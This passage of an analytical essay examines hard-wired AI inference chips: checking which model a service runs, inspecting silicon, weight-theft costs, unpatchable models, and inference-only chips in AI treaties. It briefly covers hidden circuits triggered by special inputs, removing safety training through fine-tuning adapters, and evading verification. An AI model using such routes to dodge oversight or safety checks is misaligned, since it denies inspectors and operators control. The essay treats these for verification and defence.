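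A remote user doesn't know whether the chip produced the answer, and can't check it with one quick calculation, as a Bitcoin miner can check a hash. The company could own a rack of hard-wired chips, show it to inspectors and send some requests to another machine. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calls a similar practice "routing dilution", in which a service mixes answers from the advertised model with answers from others. To rule this out, the chip would have to sign its answers with its own key, which could be extracted, as in attestation. An attacker with the key couldn't change the weights in the chip, but could sign text from any other model.

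Speed provides some evidence without a key. The HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B far faster than an H200 could run even a 3-bit copy, so a service that consistently answers new prompts at the HC1's speed is unlikely to be running that model on a GPU. It could still be running a much smaller model on fast hardware, so a user would also have to test the answers. The evidence from speed would weaken as other chips became faster.

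### Inspecting the silicon

Hard-wired chips store the weights as a physical pattern, so an inspector who can visit the datacentre can also have a laboratory take a chip apart, photograph its layers and compare them with the approved design. If the inspector has already approved the HC1's shared design, the two metal layers that differ between models would show which model the chip holds.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) estimates, in a discussion of theft, that reconstructing a 28-nanometre chip takes specialists three to six months with equipment that costs $500,000 to $2 million to buy, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. An inspector with the design files would only have to compare patterns, which should be quicker than working out an unknown circuit. But the HC1 has much finer features than a 28-nanometre chip, and Taalas keeps its method of storing weights secret, so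 an inspector would need the company's cooperation.

Taking a chip apart destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample this way. If 100 of 1,000 chips contain the wrong model, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 10 are wrong, the chance falls to about 26%. Inspectors can test many more chips by running prompts through them and comparing the answers with a reference, but these tests may miss a hidden circuit that reacts only to a special input.

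If inspectors approved the photomasks instead of the chips, they would have to trust the factory to use those masks for every wafer. They can reduce this risk by examining finished chips chosen at random from the datacentre. They then need seals, serial numbers or repeated visits to make sure nobody swaps the remaining chips. Nobody has yet demonstrated the whole procedure on a hard-wired language model.

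### What it costs to copy the weights

The effort needed to read weights out of a chip slows inspection, but it also protects them from theft. Li estimates that building the weights into a chip raises the cost of copying a model from $2,000 to more than $50,000. An attacker who breaks into a GPU server can save the weight file, but with Li's design the file would never be in memory.

The figures are very rough. Li puts the cost of copying from a GPU at $2,000 in one place, $1,000 in another and zero for the equipment in a third. His upper figure of $50,000 also doesn't fit his other estimates well. At his rental prices, it pays for only five to ten days in the laboratory, while three to six months of continuous use would cost about $450,000 to $1.8 million. Physical copying could therefore cost much more than the headline estimate, at least for the first chip.

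Li acknowledges that an attacker with physical access might also work out the weights without taking the chip apart, by measuring its power use over millions of cycles. The attack would rely on the repeatable way a circuit with fixed weights uses power. He estimates that the main instruments cost about $70,000. Nobody has shown that this works for billions of weights, and he says countermeasures would increase the chip's area and power by 10 to 20%.

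Li has tested the idea only in simulation and on a small FPGA. Even a tiny network, with about 16,000 weights, needed more than three times the logic available on the FPGA when hard-wired. He based his security estimate on equipment prices because he had no finished chip to attack.

The protection matters only for closed models, because anyone can download Llama's weights. It also depends on where the owner keeps the chips. A closed model on a GPU inside the owner's datacentre may be safer than a hard-wired copy in a product that anyone can buy and take to a laboratory.

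### A model that nobody can patch

Fixed weights help safety because the main model can't change after evaluators test it, whether through a later update or through retraining by a careless operator or a hacker. But this is of little use unless the evaluators test the version on the chip. A safety test of the original 16-bit Llama 3.1 8B doesn't cover the HC1's version, which mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights and may behave differently.

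Adapters weaken the guarantee because a LoRA adapter is a form of fine-tuning, and Zhou and colleagues list fine-tuning services among the ways people have removed a model's safety training. A chip meant to preserve an evaluated model would have to accept only approved adapters or none, and would then lose much of the flexibility that makes a fixed model practical.

The main disadvantage of hard-wired chips is that a flaw found after manufacture stays in the main weights. Suppose testers discover a type of prompt that makes the model give dangerous instructions. A GPU operator can load retrained weights as soon as the developer has them. Until new chips arrive, which would take two months even by Taalas's own estimate, the owner of hard-wired chips can only filter prompts and answers, change the hidden instructions, try an adapter or switch the service off.

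A datacentre can do this centrally, but a toy or car with a hard-wired model may not be connected to the internet, and some owners will ignore a recall. Li considers his design suitable for products that need a new model only every year or two, but not for anything that has to learn during use.

He also suggests a compromise that puts the feed-forward weights in the wiring and some of the attention weights in SRAM. He estimates that this would keep 70 to 80% of the energy savings while allowing limited updates. But someone could also use those updates to alter the model, so inspectors would again need to check the contents of the memory.

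An operator of ordinary GPUs can get some of the same stability by requiring approval for every new weight file and using attestation to show which one is loaded. These controls are easier to defeat than weights wired into the chip, but they let the people in charge correct a mistake. For models that developers are still learning to make safe, being able to correct mistakes probably matters more than immutability. The case for immutability is stronger for a small model with a narrow job, because a flaw can do less harm and the owner has little reason to change the model.

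### Inference-only chips in AI agreements

Some proposed international agreements would limit the training of powerful AI models while letting people use existing ones. Compliance is hard to check on GPUs because the same machine can do both. If some chips could run models but not train them, inspectors could concentrate on the rest.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests two ways to get inference-only chips. Companies could make hardware that is efficient at inference but poor at training, with Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Etched's Sohu as starting points. According to the paper, making this hardware inefficient enough at training may take further work. Alternatively, engineers could restrict existing chips with new firmware, better chip security and operating licences, perhaps using tamper-resistant hardware that enforces agreed rules.

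Training runs the model forwards, then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error. A programmable inference chip can do the matrix multiplications in both directions, even if it lacks some of the memory or precision that would make them fast. A hard-wired chip can't adjust its main weights.

| Element of the proposals | What companies have shown |
|---|---|
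| Chips designed mainly for inference | Several are in use, but Google's TPU 8i can also train |
| A chip that can't retrain its main weights | The HC1 works, with a small model |
| A programmable chip that is useless for training | Jalapeño isn't designed for training, but OpenAI hasn't shown that nobody could use it that way |
| A chip restricted to transformers | Etched abandoned its original Sohu plan |

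"Poor at training" is also a matter of degree. If a chip trains at a tenth of a GPU's speed, a government could in theory make up the difference with ten times as many chips. The makers of today's inference chips left out training features to save money, and had no reason to prevent a determined owner from working around the limits. A treaty would need experts to test the chips by trying to train models on them, and then a rule for how much training ability is acceptable.

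Inference chips can also help to train models that run elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to favour the better ones. Inference chips can produce the answers while a smaller number of GPUs adjust the weights. A hard-wired chip is less useful for this because its weights are fixed, but it can cheaply generate training text for another model. An agreement that excluded all inference chips would therefore underestimate how much computing was available for training.

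*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines agreements that set a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors must verify that nobody uses computing power above this threshold to break the rules. A chip that really couldn't train models would be simpler to account for than a GPU, provided inspectors knew where it was and that it matched the approved design. The paper covers AI accelerators, not consumer GPUs or CPUs, and considers only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

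Hard-wired chips do not reveal undeclared hardware. A government could replace every GPU in its declared datacentres with chips that run only one approved model and still train a new model elsewhere. Inspectors would need chip sales records, site visits or other evidence to find the hardware used for training.
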